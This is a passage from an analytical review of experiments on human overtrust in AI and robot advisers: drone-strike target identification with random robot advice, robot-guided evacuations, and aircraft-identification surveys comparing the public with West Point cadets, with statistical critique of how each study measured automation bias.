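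The robot's agreement may be as dangerous as its disagreement, although agreement hardly ever changed an answer. When the robot agreed with them, participants became about 16 points more confident, even though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An operator who fires only when she feels at least 70% sure would hold fire at 55% but shoot at 71%. Confidence ratings are not true probabilities, and the researchers did not report whether the extra confidence made anyone more willing to fire. But counting only changed answers would miss this influence.

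### Robots that had visibly erred

Participants in the drone task heard that the robot could make mistakes but never saw it make one. Alan Wagner, who co-wrote the study, had already helped test whether people stop following a robot after watching it fail. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) described a mock fire in which a robot led volunteers to a conference room. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles.

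The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway she had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, although half of them had just seen it perform badly. The whole project, including runs with other kinds of failure, involved 42 people. Paul Robinette, who ran it for his doctorate, told the magazine R&D World that 37 followed the robot, two waited with it for more instructions and three left by the marked exit.

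Following the robot was not clearly a mistake, because there was smoke in the hallway back to the entrance and a cautious person might have chosen another way out even without a robot. Obeying was harder to defend when the robot directed volunteers towards a dark room blocked by furniture, but a few still did. The volunteers also knew that they were taking part in some kind of research. The review *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes a study in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about being in an experiment.

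In virtual evacuations, visible errors had more effect. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports an online experiment in which 75% of people followed a robot that led them to an exit. This fell to 60% if the robot had made an earlier mistake, 45% if a crowd ran the other way, and less than 12% if both happened. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, then had the robot display a message when there was both a mistake and a crowd. When it claimed to know the closest exit, 44% followed, although it offered no proof and both exits were equally far away.

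These results suggest that a competing source of information, such as a fleeing crowd, can weaken a robot's influence, and that the robot can regain much of it by merely claiming to be knowledgeable. Participants in the drone task had no crowd to follow, and their robot had told them it was programmed to process such images.

The reason people forgave the robot in the mock fire but not in the simulations is uncertain. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may increase trust, perhaps because frightened people are glad to hand over responsibility. The robot's physical presence alone seems unlikely to explain the difference. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 young men talked and made joint decisions with a humanoid robot in the same room. The robot's errors reduced their trust and its influence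 on them, whether it gestured or stayed still. However, the men were not in danger or short of time. Wagner writes that attempts to confirm his simulation results with physical robots have had mixed success, so neither the mock fire nor the online figures can safely be used to predict how people would behave in a real emergency.

### The simulated shooting

The Merced and Penn State researchers used virtual reality to create fear without putting anyone at risk. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) and a 2023 paper by Holbrook and colleagues on overtrust during crises describe the design. A participant meets a physical robot, puts on a headset and tours virtual university buildings with a copy of the robot. In the first building the robot encourages her to explore, and it later tells her she may leave by any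 exit. The researchers included this so that nobody would follow the robot later just because the simulation seemed to require it.

In the second building the robot gets lost twice. Gunshots and screams follow, and the participant sees a bystander die. The robot, which is humanoid in one condition and less humanlike in another, then urges her to hide instead of using nearby exits. Later it tries to lead her towards a distant exit near the gunman, although she has seen others escape through closer ones. In a third condition, the robot announces that it will power down and gives no advice. This condition shows what people do on their own, a comparison that the mock fire lacked.

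The group does not appear to have published full results. The 2023 paper reports only that participants took the crisis seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier studies with real robots. UC Merced's profile of the laboratory adds that people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, and that in one study more than half delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay. The profile gives no sample sizes or comparison figures. A later paper from Wagner's laboratory (McClurg and Wagner, 2025) also uses a virtual school shooting, but it had participants play the gunman to test whether robots could distract and delay him.

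If the finding about humanoids holds up, it would differ from the drone results, where shape hardly mattered, and would fit the idea that the importance of a human form depends on the task. The figure for delayed evacuation is hard to interpret without the condition in which the robot gave no advice, because many people hide from a gunman anyway. Wagner says in his own 2021 article that a robot should guide students and staff to shelter in place during a school shooting. Following a robot towards the gunman, past exits that others have just used safely, would be much stronger evidence of overtrust than staying hidden on its advice.

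## What advice given at random can and cannot show

A participant in the Merced experiments who changed her answer because the robot disagreed was following worthless advice. Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which fits their definition because she underestimated the chance that the advice was faulty. Her belief may still have been reasonable, though, and whether it was affects what the experiments imply about operators whose systems have some real skill.

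### When it pays to change an answer

As before, let *h* be a participant's accuracy and *a* the adviser's, and assume that their mistakes are unrelated. The adviser is right and she is wrong with probability *a*(1 − *h*), and the reverse happens with probability *h*(1 − *a*). She does better by switching if

*a*(1 − *h*) > *h*(1 − *a*).

Multiplying out gives *a* − *ah* > *h* − *ah*, which reduces to *a* > *h*, so she only needs to know whether the adviser is better than she is.

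Suppose a person's own answers are right 55% of the time. If the robot is right 75% of the time, then when they disagree it is right with probability 0.3375 / 0.475, or about 71%, and she should switch to its answer. If the robot is guessing, that probability is 0.225 / 0.5, or 45%, and she should keep her own. The photograph, the robot's words and her memory may be identical in both cases, and then only her belief about the robot's accuracy gives her a reason to act differently.

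Participants in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. For anyone who believed this, switching was the right decision, and the mistake was the belief itself. Guo and colleagues separate mistaken beliefs about an AI's accuracy from bad choices made despite knowing its accuracy, because the two call for different remedies. People who misjudge how often the AI is right may need to see its test results. Those who know its accuracy and still choose badly may need better incentives, a clearer display, or a procedure that makes them stop and think.

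Holbrook and colleagues suggest measures such as a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or advice that appears only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. In the drone task, deliberation might help a participant recover a faint memory of the symbol, but she would learn nothing about the robot's accuracy. If a false belief about that accuracy caused most of the reversals, showing participants the robot's test results would probably help more.

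The rule applies to each photograph separately, since a participant may have seen one symbol clearly and missed the next. Someone who is 95% sure of a symbol should keep her answer when the adviser disagrees, even if she believes the adviser is right 90% of the time. Participants did keep their answers more often when they felt surer, which is consistent with the rule.

The students' confidence fits less well, since on average it did not rise when they switched. Their ratings look more like those of people who thought the robot was about as good as they were. In that case each answer is equally likely to be right and the rule favours neither. Guo and colleagues argue that over-reliance matters less when the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right, and that counting only the wrong answers accepted hides this. However, by the published averages, about 66% of the answers the students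 abandoned had been correct, though without feedback they could not have known this.

Firing a missile requires more certainty than labelling a target. Suppose that the participant with 55% accuracy answers "ally" and a robot that she believes to be 75% accurate says "enemy". Enemies and allies are equally common, so she should now put the chance of an enemy at 71% and change her label. If she considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a missed enemy, she needs to be 90% sure before she fires, so she should accept the robot's label and still withdraw. She could reasonably fire on its advice only if she believed it was right about 92% of the time. The briefing's warning about surviving enemies weakened this reason for restraint, because people who accepted that the two mistakes were equally bad did not need to be more certain to fire than to choose a label.

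### Whether twelve trials could expose the robot

Holbrook and colleagues anticipate the argument that participants had no reason to doubt the robot. They write that one might have expected people to disregard an adviser that admitted it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time.

Frequent disagreement with a robot is weak evidence that its advice is poor. A robot that is right 90% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time will disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of trials. In twelve trials, the person should expect about four disagreements but will see six or more about 19% of the time, so six would not be unusual even with a very good robot.

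A robot that guesses has about a 23% chance of disagreeing exactly six times in twelve, while the 90% robot has about a 12% chance. Six disagreements should therefore roughly double the odds that the robot is guessing. A participant who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the robot was guessing should have raised that to about 18% by the end, when she had already made all her decisions. The practice trial, in which the robot agreed with her, should have made her slightly less suspicious.

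A moderately good robot would have been even harder to tell from a useless one. If the robot were right 75% of the time and the participant 65%, they would disagree in 42.5% of trials, and six or more disagreements would occur about 40% of the time. A person with 70% accuracy would need about 80 trials to distinguish even the 90% robot from a guessing one by counting disagreements, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good robot and a 10% risk of accepting the guessing one. A participant who thought she was guessing could learn nothing from the count, because someone who guesses disagrees with any adviser half the time, however accurate the adviser is.

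Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people can judge an adviser without ever learning the right answers. Their 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and said which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each volunteer would be right about 71% of the time, close to the students' accuracy in the drone task. Volunteers then heard a recorded adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. The four advisers differed in how often they were right and in how well their expressed confidence matched their accuracy. Half of the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback. Both groups valued the more accurate advisers.

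Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people without feedback judge advisers by using their own confidence, so they lose more trust in an adviser who contradicts them when they are sure than in one who contradicts them when they are guessing. In the drone task, weighing disagreements by confidence could have been a much better way to detect a guessing robot than counting them. On a photograph where the participant is 95% likely to be right, a robot with 90% accuracy will contradict her only 14% of the time, whereas a guessing robot will do so half the time. If she remembered four photographs this clearly and the robot contradicted her on two of them, the odds that it was guessing would rise about fourfold, which would raise an initial probability of 10% to about 32%.

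Even then, she would have had reason to listen to the robot. With a 32% chance that it was guessing and a 68% chance that it was right nine times in ten, she should have expected it to be right about 77% of the time, which is better than the students' average of 72%. She would have needed more clear memories, or more doubt at the start, to justify ignoring it altogether.

Pescetelli and Yeung's volunteers also had the advantage of meeting each adviser repeatedly and being able to compare it with three others. The Merced participants had a single robot and twelve trials in the drone task. The article in *Scientific Reports* gives only averages over those trials, which do not show whether participants grew more sceptical over time. A fall in reversals towards the end would suggest that some had begun to notice that the advice was random, and anyone could check for one in the public data.

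Longer tasks give people more chance to learn. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) describes a virtual-reality drone task with 300 trials per participant, in which a coloured aiming mark shows whether an AI has labelled an object a target. The researchers told participants that the AI was imperfect and that the final judgment was theirs. But participants saw the AI's label before answering and had to respond while it was on the screen, so they had no first answer of their own to compare with it.

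### The same behaviour with a better adviser

Because the Merced robot's advice was random, every reversal counted as a failure of judgment. The same readiness to reverse could help or harm an operator, depending on how accurate her system is. The published averages allow an estimate of the effect.

When the advice disagreed with their answers, the students gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The table shows how accurate they would be overall if they gave up answers at the same rates with better advisers, assuming that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to theirs and that they always keep an answer the adviser agrees with.

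| Adviser's accuracy | Trials with disagreement | Students' final accuracy | Accuracy if they always followed the adviser | Accuracy if they never did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 50% | 63% | 50% | 72% |
| 70% | 41% | 75% | 70% | 72% |
| 80% | 37% | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 32% | 86% | 90% | 72% |

The students' behaviour would have improved their accuracy with any adviser that was right more than about 66% of the time. With a 70% accurate adviser, they would have done better than either they or the adviser could alone, because they kept right answers more often than wrong ones. With a 90% accurate adviser, they would have gained 14 percentage points but still kept their own answers too often. People would probably trust a visibly better adviser more, so these figures do not predict how students would behave. They do show that whether a reversal rate of 58% is too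 high or too low depends on the adviser's accuracy.

This also complicates the advice Holbrook drew from the results in UC Merced's press release, where he called for "healthy skepticism about AI", especially in life-or-death decisions. Scepticism that responds to signs of error would help with any adviser, but being equally sceptical of all advice would have gained the students nine points with the random robot and would lose them 14 with the 90%-accurate one. If the better robot were helping to tell enemies from civilians, many of the additional errors would result in deaths.

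Holbrook and colleagues consider the argument that money would be better spent on making AI reliable than on reducing people's overtrust. They accept it for narrow tasks in which AI can clearly outperform people. They doubt it where a decision depends on understanding a whole situation, or where developers train a system on biased human judgments. They add that developers cannot easily correct a system's errors when the truth about past strikes is uncertain or systematically distorted. This last problem is especially damaging to the switching rule, because an operator can compare her system's accuracy with her own only if somebody has measured both, and an armed force that does not know whom it killed cannot measure them reliably.

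The table uses the students' figures because they agree with the researchers' model, while the published percentages for the online participants do not. The students reversed 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so the odds of a reversal were about 2.2 times as high for a wrong answer. The model's coefficient, read on a log-odds scale, gives about 2.3. For the online participants, the published percentages imply odds only 0.7 times as high for wrong answers, but the model gives 2.1. If the model is correct, the online participants reversed roughly 62% of their right answers and 77% of their wrong ones.

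Random advice is useful in a short experiment because it often conflicts with participants' judgments and is wrong half the time, which gives researchers many chances to observe someone being misled. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, instead simulated a system with 75% accuracy, to produce enough errors to measure over-reliance without making participants distrust the system. Like the Merced team, its researchers told participants that the system could make mistakes but not how often. Participants could do better by following the advice but worse by following it too much, so a study of this kind can detect both over-reliance and under-reliance, while the Merced design can detect only over-reliance.

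### Remembering a symbol and recognizing an enemy

The drone task tested whether participants could remember symbols, not whether they could tell a barracks from a home by its appearance. People find this hard when pictures appear at one and a half per second, but a computer with a working camera could store eight symbols without error. A participant who reasoned this way would have expected the robot to be nearly perfect, and the robot encouraged that expectation by claiming that it was programmed for such images and by turning to watch them.

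A targeting system has a harder task than the robot did, because it must infer who somebody is from a shape, a movement or a pattern of telephone calls, without a label that gives the answer. People may know this and trust such a system less than they trusted the robot. Or they may extend their trust in a computer's memory to a task that requires interpretation. Holbrook warned of this second possibility in the press release, saying that people see AI do something extraordinary in one domain and assume it will be just as good in another. The experiments do not test that claim, because participants saw the robot do only one task.

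Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats. They write that they designed it to make the decision feel grave, and they ask for follow-up studies with more realistic tasks. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the task was artificial, but it also limits what others can claim from the results. The experiments show that people will defer to a machine on a subject where they have good reason to think machines excel, but provide little evidence about how readily people would defer where machines are known to struggle.

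Participants had no way to check the robot's competence, and they trusted it partly because the people in charge had presented it as competent. An operator who receives a new system from her own command is in much the same position. If the system is worse than its developers claim, she may be misled even though her trust in it was reasonable. The fault then lies mainly with whoever tested and approved the system, and telling her to be more careful would not fix the problem.

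### Missing comparisons

Holbrook and colleagues concede that uncertain people tend to change their minds when someone disagrees with them, but say it happened surprisingly often. Judging how much of this was due to the adviser being a machine would require a group that received the same random advice from a person. If that group had changed their minds just as often, the finding would concern disagreement in general and not AI. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, which compares research on human and AI advisers, finds that people may judge the two differently on qualities such as competence, depending on the decision, so the result cannot be assumed. Kahn and colleagues made this comparison in their aircraft experiments by attributing some recommendations to an AI and others to a human analyst.

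An operator who defers to a faulty system is not an effective check on it, even if she would also have deferred to a faulty colleague. Comparing deference to AI with deference to people matters more for choosing a remedy, because lessons about the weaknesses of AI would do little for people who defer to anyone who sounds sure.

The experiments also lacked a group that was told the robot was guessing. Participants may have changed answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The researchers had supplied a partner to help, asked every question twice and programmed the talking robots to thank people for changing their minds. A participant might reasonably infer from the university's effort that the robot knew something. If people who knew the advice was random had still reversed their answers in, say, 20% of disagreements, trust could hardly explain those reversals.

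The link between intelligence ratings and reversals suggests that belief in the robot's ability played a part, but it cannot show how large. Holbrook and colleagues took more direct precautions in their virtual-reality work, where the robot told participants that they could use any exit and asked them to lead the way out of the first building, so that they practised acting without its guidance. In the drone task, the only such precaution was the robot's statement that the final decisions were the participants' own.

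The participants were students and paid volunteers, and none of the reported selection criteria involved military experience. Raees and Papangelis found that research on reliance also depends on lay people and online workers, and that about a third of the studies used simulated AI. They caution that testing such workers on complex tasks may not show how the intended users would rely on a system. Training could make soldiers more suspicious of advice by giving them experience with imperfect sensors, or less suspicious by getting them used to acting on reports from others. Holbrook and colleagues call for tests with military, police and emergency medical staff.

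The experiments put no real lives at risk, and the published methods mention no reward for accuracy, so some participants may have agreed with the robot to save effort. Two findings count against this: participants said they took the task seriously, and they changed their answer from "enemy" to "ally" more readily than from "ally" to "enemy". But they could have cared about the simulated civilians and still tried less hard than they would have if the civilians were real.

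Real danger might not make people more careful. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task was demanding but not particularly stressful, and they suspect that stress would increase trust by making people keener to act effectively and to bond with their teammates. To raise the stakes, the group has been adding a full-body suit to its virtual emergencies. The suit delivers electrical stimulation through 90 channels, so that a simulated injury hurts. This would test how people behave when they are in danger themselves, but it cannot reproduce the situation of a drone operator, who sits far from the target and mainly risks harming others.

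The university's press release extends the findings to police officers, to paramedics deciding whom to treat first and, "to some degree", to people buying a home. Police officers and paramedics do face urgent choices with incomplete information. A home buyer has weeks to consult other people and can inspect the house, so most of the conditions that made the robot persuasive are absent.

No independent team appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of the experiments. The online study reproduced the main result with a larger and more varied sample, so the high rate of reversal is unlikely to be a fluke of one group of students. But the same researchers ran it with the same photographs, script and random advice, so any faults in the original design would also affect it.

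## Survey experiments on identifying aircraft, with the public and West Point cadets

The Merced experiments did not compare the robot with a human adviser or recruit soldiers. Two survey experiments on identifying aircraft partly address both limitations. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, ran the first in 2022. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the answers of about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The final version appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). In 2025 they and a colleague gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the academy that trains officers for the US Army.

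### The aircraft task

A participant looks at a picture of an aircraft and decides whether it belongs to her own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide shows how the two militaries' aircraft differ in wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. She starts with five untimed practice rounds and learns after each one whether she was right. In the ten rounds that follow, she has 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The first five are easier because enough of each feature is visible to identify the aircraft. In the harder five, one feature is completely hidden, so she cannot confirm her answer.

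She then reads a recommendation from a supposed member of her team. The screen reminds her of her first answer, and she confirms or changes it. The researchers randomly assigned each round to one of nine conditions. Eight of them combine two kinds of adviser, two descriptions of the adviser, and right or wrong advice:

| Adviser | "Extensive testing and training" | "Still undergoing testing" |
|---|---|---|
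| AI algorithm | Right advice / wrong advice | Right advice / wrong advice |
| Human analyst | Right advice / wrong advice | Right advice / wrong advice |

In the ninth, the participant reads that her team cannot reach her, and her first answer stands.

The advice was therefore right half the time however the researchers described the adviser, so the one with "extensive testing" was no more accurate than the unfinished one. As in the drone task, the advice carried no information about the target and contradicted participants in about half of the advised rounds. But participants in the aircraft task could check the advice themselves, at least in the easier rounds.

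Few participants seem to have been able to identify the aircraft. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Either the task was hard even with a guide and unlimited time, or many people paid little attention. People who are guessing do no worse, on average, when they switch to the answer of an adviser who is also guessing, so the survey can show what makes people switch but is a poor measure of the harm that switching does.

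### What made people change their answers

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated how several influences moved this rate, in percentage points:

| | AI algorithm | Human analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Harder round rather than easier | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| "Extensive testing" rather than "still undergoing testing" | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Each additional practice round correct | −1.1 | −0.8 |

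With about 40,000 rounds for each adviser, even effects this small are statistically reliable. The effect of described testing is the most surprising, because people who read that an adviser was unfinished followed it almost as often as people who read that it was ready for use.

Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, although they did not ask participants how confident they felt. Participants who got no practice rounds right later changed more than 25% of their answers on an AI's advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. When the advice came from the well-tested human analyst, people followed it about 24% of the time regardless of their own scores. Most of the variation in practice scores was luck, since five rounds would produce about 85% of the observed variance even if everyone had the same 53% chance of being right. But participants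 could not tell luck from skill, so good results may have made them more confident either way.

In the main regression, switching is 4.5 points higher when the adviser is an AI, but this may not reflect a preference for a machine's advice. The comparison group includes the human analyst's rounds and about 10,000 rounds with no adviser, in which nobody could switch. These make up about a fifth of the group. If people followed both advisers 23% of the time, the comparison group's average would be 0.8 × 23%, or 18.4%, and the regression would show a gap of 4.6 points even though people followed the AI no more often than the human.

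When Horowitz and Kahn compared the advisers directly, people switched most often for a well-tested human. Among the unfinished advisers, they switched more often for the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public expects any algorithm, even an incomplete one, to beat a novice analyst. The differences were small, so people gave way to a human about as readily as to a machine, at least when the advice arrived as a line of text. The Merced research did not include this comparison.

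The results on attitudes to AI are harder to interpret. Participants with below-median trust in AI responded little to the description of its testing, while those with more trust switched their answers more often when the AI was described as well tested. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who trust AI are more likely to follow it. But the coefficient for "AI sentiment" is negative in all four models that include it, which would imply the opposite unless high scores mean unfavourable views of AI.

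### Knowledge of AI and the Dunning-Kruger curve

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability. Horowitz and Kahn draw on a related idea, the "beginner's bubble", in which people become overconfident after learning a little, and the overconfidence fades with experience. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who knew a little would rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as they should.

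To test this, they built an index of "AI background" from 0 to 1. It combines familiarity with AI, experience with programming and AI products, and answers to two quiz questions, which only 25 of the 9,016 participants got entirely right. With other influences held constant, the predicted chance of switching answers on an AI's advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% at the top. For familiarity alone, the chance rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

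The fall at the top is less secure than these figures suggest. If *x* is a person's score on the index, the published model adds

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

to the log-odds of switching. This expression is greatest at *x* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so for the great majority more background went with more switching. The predicted 16% matches a score of 1, which nobody had. At 0.86, the highest score in the published summary, the model gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background at all. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.23, but there too the decline depends on the small group with a strong background.

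The curve is also a problematic measure of error, because the advice was right as often as it was wrong, so changing an answer could correct a mistake as easily as cause one. A group that switches 25% of the time is not necessarily more biased than one that switches 20%. Horowitz and Kahn could not test whether overconfidence caused the rise, because they did not ask people how well they thought they understood AI.

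Their appendix provides better evidence by examining whether changes of answer were for the better. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is consistent with calibrated reliance, but it applies to only one subgroup, and few people had the highest AI background scores.

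Other researchers have looked for a Dunning-Kruger effect in the use of AI and found different patterns. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an AI's advice. RealKM's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) describes research in which people with higher AI literacy were more likely to overestimate their competence. Overconfidence in one's own skill lowers reliance on a machine, while overconfidence in the machine raises it, and a course on AI might increase either kind. The Dunning-Kruger effect is therefore only one possible explanation of the shallow hump in how often people switch in the aircraft survey.

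### Cadets compared with the public

For the second experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin of West Point invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 of them completed the survey in May 2025. The cadets received a little course credit for finishing, regardless of their accuracy. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

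Kahn and colleagues started with two opposite predictions. Cadets might rely on AI more than civilians do, because officers work under pressure to decide quickly and may not understand the technology's limits. Or they might rely on it less, because West Point teaches them about AI and they expect to use such systems in combat. The results favoured the second prediction:

| | Cadets | Matched public |
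|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| … from an AI / from a human analyst | 6.5% / 6.1% | 12.1% / 11.1% |
| … from a well-tested / an unfinished adviser | 8.5% / 4.6% | 11.7% / 11.4% |
| Automation bias | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers slightly more than half as often as the public did. They changed them nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was unfinished. The matched members of the public changed theirs almost as often for the unfinished adviser as for the well-tested one. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' confidence in a system depended on the evidence for it.

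The same paper's summary statistics give higher switching rates, 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public. These are about twice the rates in its discussion of results, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The higher figures are probably the shares of all advised rounds in which people switched, because 23% is also the rate in the full survey from which the 702 people came. The lower figures might count only some switches, such as those towards wrong advice. The cadets switched about 40% less often than the public in both sets, so the choice of set barely affects the comparison between the groups, but it matters when comparing these rates with another experiment's.

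### What the study counted as bias and aversion

Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their percentages seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed. The 702 members of the public completed 3,510 easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 1,560 of those rounds had AI advice, close to the paper's total of 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives about 524, and the paper gives 516. If the totals included only contradictions, they would be about half as large.

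This makes the automation bias rates look low, because wrong advice came up in only half of these rounds. A rate of 9.0% of all rounds is about 18% of the rounds with wrong advice. A separate regression on those rounds confirms this, predicting 18.2% for the public (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4% to 12.1%). The intervals do not overlap, but the cadets' figure is based on only 20 changed answers.

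Even these rates include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, and so had no right answer to give up. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, the public gave up about 35% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and the cadets about 11%. The timed rounds were probably harder than the practice rounds, so both percentages may be somewhat too low, but the gap between the groups is wider than in the published rates.

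The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. About half of the rounds had correct advice, so a rate of 45% means that people kept their answers in roughly nine out of ten of those rounds. In many of them, the answer must already have been right. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly would keep her answer whenever the AI was right, because it would agree with her, and she would be counted as showing algorithm aversion in 50% of her rounds.

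Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice, and that cadets were as averse to algorithms as the public. Both conclusions are unreliable if the count of rejected advice includes cases where people already agreed with the AI. The cadets' first answers were right more often, which would raise their apparent aversion even if they were more willing than the public to accept a correction. To measure aversion, the researchers would need the share of wrong first answers that people kept after the AI correctly contradicted them.

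The test of a human who is supposed to catch a machine's errors is how often the final answer is right when the machine is wrong. On the same assumption about first answers, cadets ended with the right answer in about 69% of the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, and the public in about 34%. Cadets deferred to the AI and gave up a right answer in about 8% of these rounds, and training them to resist it could have prevented only those failures. In the other 23%, they would have made the AI's mistake on their own.

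### Whether military education explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated, but concede that they cannot prove it. The cadets' skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation. A person should switch only if she thinks the adviser is more accurate than she is, and an adviser must be much more accurate to improve on someone who is right 77% of the time than on someone right 52% of the time. The cadets had also just learned during practice that they were good at the task, so they had reason to keep more of their answers even if they viewed AI exactly as the public did.

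After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and beliefs about AI, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 0.39 times the public's. But a score from five practice rounds is a rough measure of skill. Among the matched public, chance alone would produce about four-fifths of the variance in those scores. Adjusting for them therefore removes only part of the effect of skill, and the rest appears in the results as an effect of West Point.

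The cadets changed their answers 54% as often as the public when an AI advised them and 55% as often when a human analyst did. If lessons about AI had made the cadets cautious, they should have differed from the public mainly when the adviser was an AI. Skill would make them hold on to their answers about equally with either adviser, and general training in making decisions might too, but a better understanding of algorithms would not.

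AI background does not explain the difference either, as it had no significant effect in the regression. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets, with an average score of 0.41 against the public's 0.25, were further along the Dunning-Kruger curve towards accurate calibration. But the curve fitted to the 2022 survey peaks at about 0.42. The two papers weight the index differently, and with the original weights the cadets' average would be about 0.39, still close to the peak. According to the curve, cadets should have switched slightly more often than the public, but they switched much less.

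The best evidence that the cadets' education mattered is their response to descriptions of how well the AI had been tested, which is harder to explain by skill. Civilians who were good at the task showed a similar but proportionally weaker pattern. In the 2022 survey, people with perfect practice scores followed a well-tested AI about 20% of the time and an unfinished one 16% of the time, while those who had done badly hardly distinguished between them. The cadets may have learned to ask how well a system has been tested, or they may have read the screen more carefully than people filling in an online survey.

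The cadets were sensible to consider how the adviser was described, but this also meant that a misleading description could sway them. They learned only that the adviser had been tested extensively, not how well it had performed, and it was wrong half the time in this experiment.

Another difficulty is that the surveys were three years apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them. Kahn and colleagues reply that knowledge of technology does not help anyone recognize an aircraft, but the worry is that ChatGPT may have changed people's willingness to believe a machine. They also say that the average person's understanding of AI may not have changed much, especially outside the United States. This is hard to reconcile with their own remark that the cadets' higher AI scores are partly due to the spread of AI tools since 2022. Finally, they argue that people who had learned a little would still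 be at an early stage of the curve, but that curve did not predict the cadets' behaviour.

The gap in time is probably not the main explanation, though. Experience with chatbots might change how people treat an algorithm's advice, but it should have little effect on how they treat a human analyst's advice, which the cadets also resisted.

The groups differed in other ways. The matched public came from nine countries, and the researchers did not adjust for nationality. Comparing the cadets with American students alone would remove that difference, but the 2022 survey probably includes fewer than a hundred such students. West Point also selects its students, and people who choose a military career may be more interested in telling aircraft apart. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been keener than the rest. Kahn and colleagues could hardly have assigned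 people to military education at random, but they could compare new cadets with those about to graduate, or give a course on AI to a randomly chosen half of a class.

Evidence from other fields gives no general reason to expect experience to protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study of mammogram readings in which less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow an AI. It also cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to errors of omission, a kind of error the aircraft survey could not detect. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious mistakes, and recommend changes to design and procedures as well as training.

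The cadets were more excited about AI than the public and also more worried about its dangers. They were much less likely to call it sinister, but they had more doubts about its accuracy. Among the public, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7. Beliefs about AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for other differences, although scepticism about its accuracy is a plausible reason to keep one's answer.

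### The aircraft and drone rates on one scale

Much of the gap between the cadets' 6.5% and the Merced figure of about two-thirds comes from the denominators. Holbrook and colleagues divide reversals by the number of disagreements, while the aircraft researchers divide them by the number of advised rounds. In both designs the adviser disagreed about half the time, so doubling the aircraft rates gives an upper limit for the share of disagreements in which people changed their answers. The true share is a little lower, because some people change their answers even after the adviser agrees.

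| | Changed, as a share of all advised trials | Changed, as a share of disagreements |
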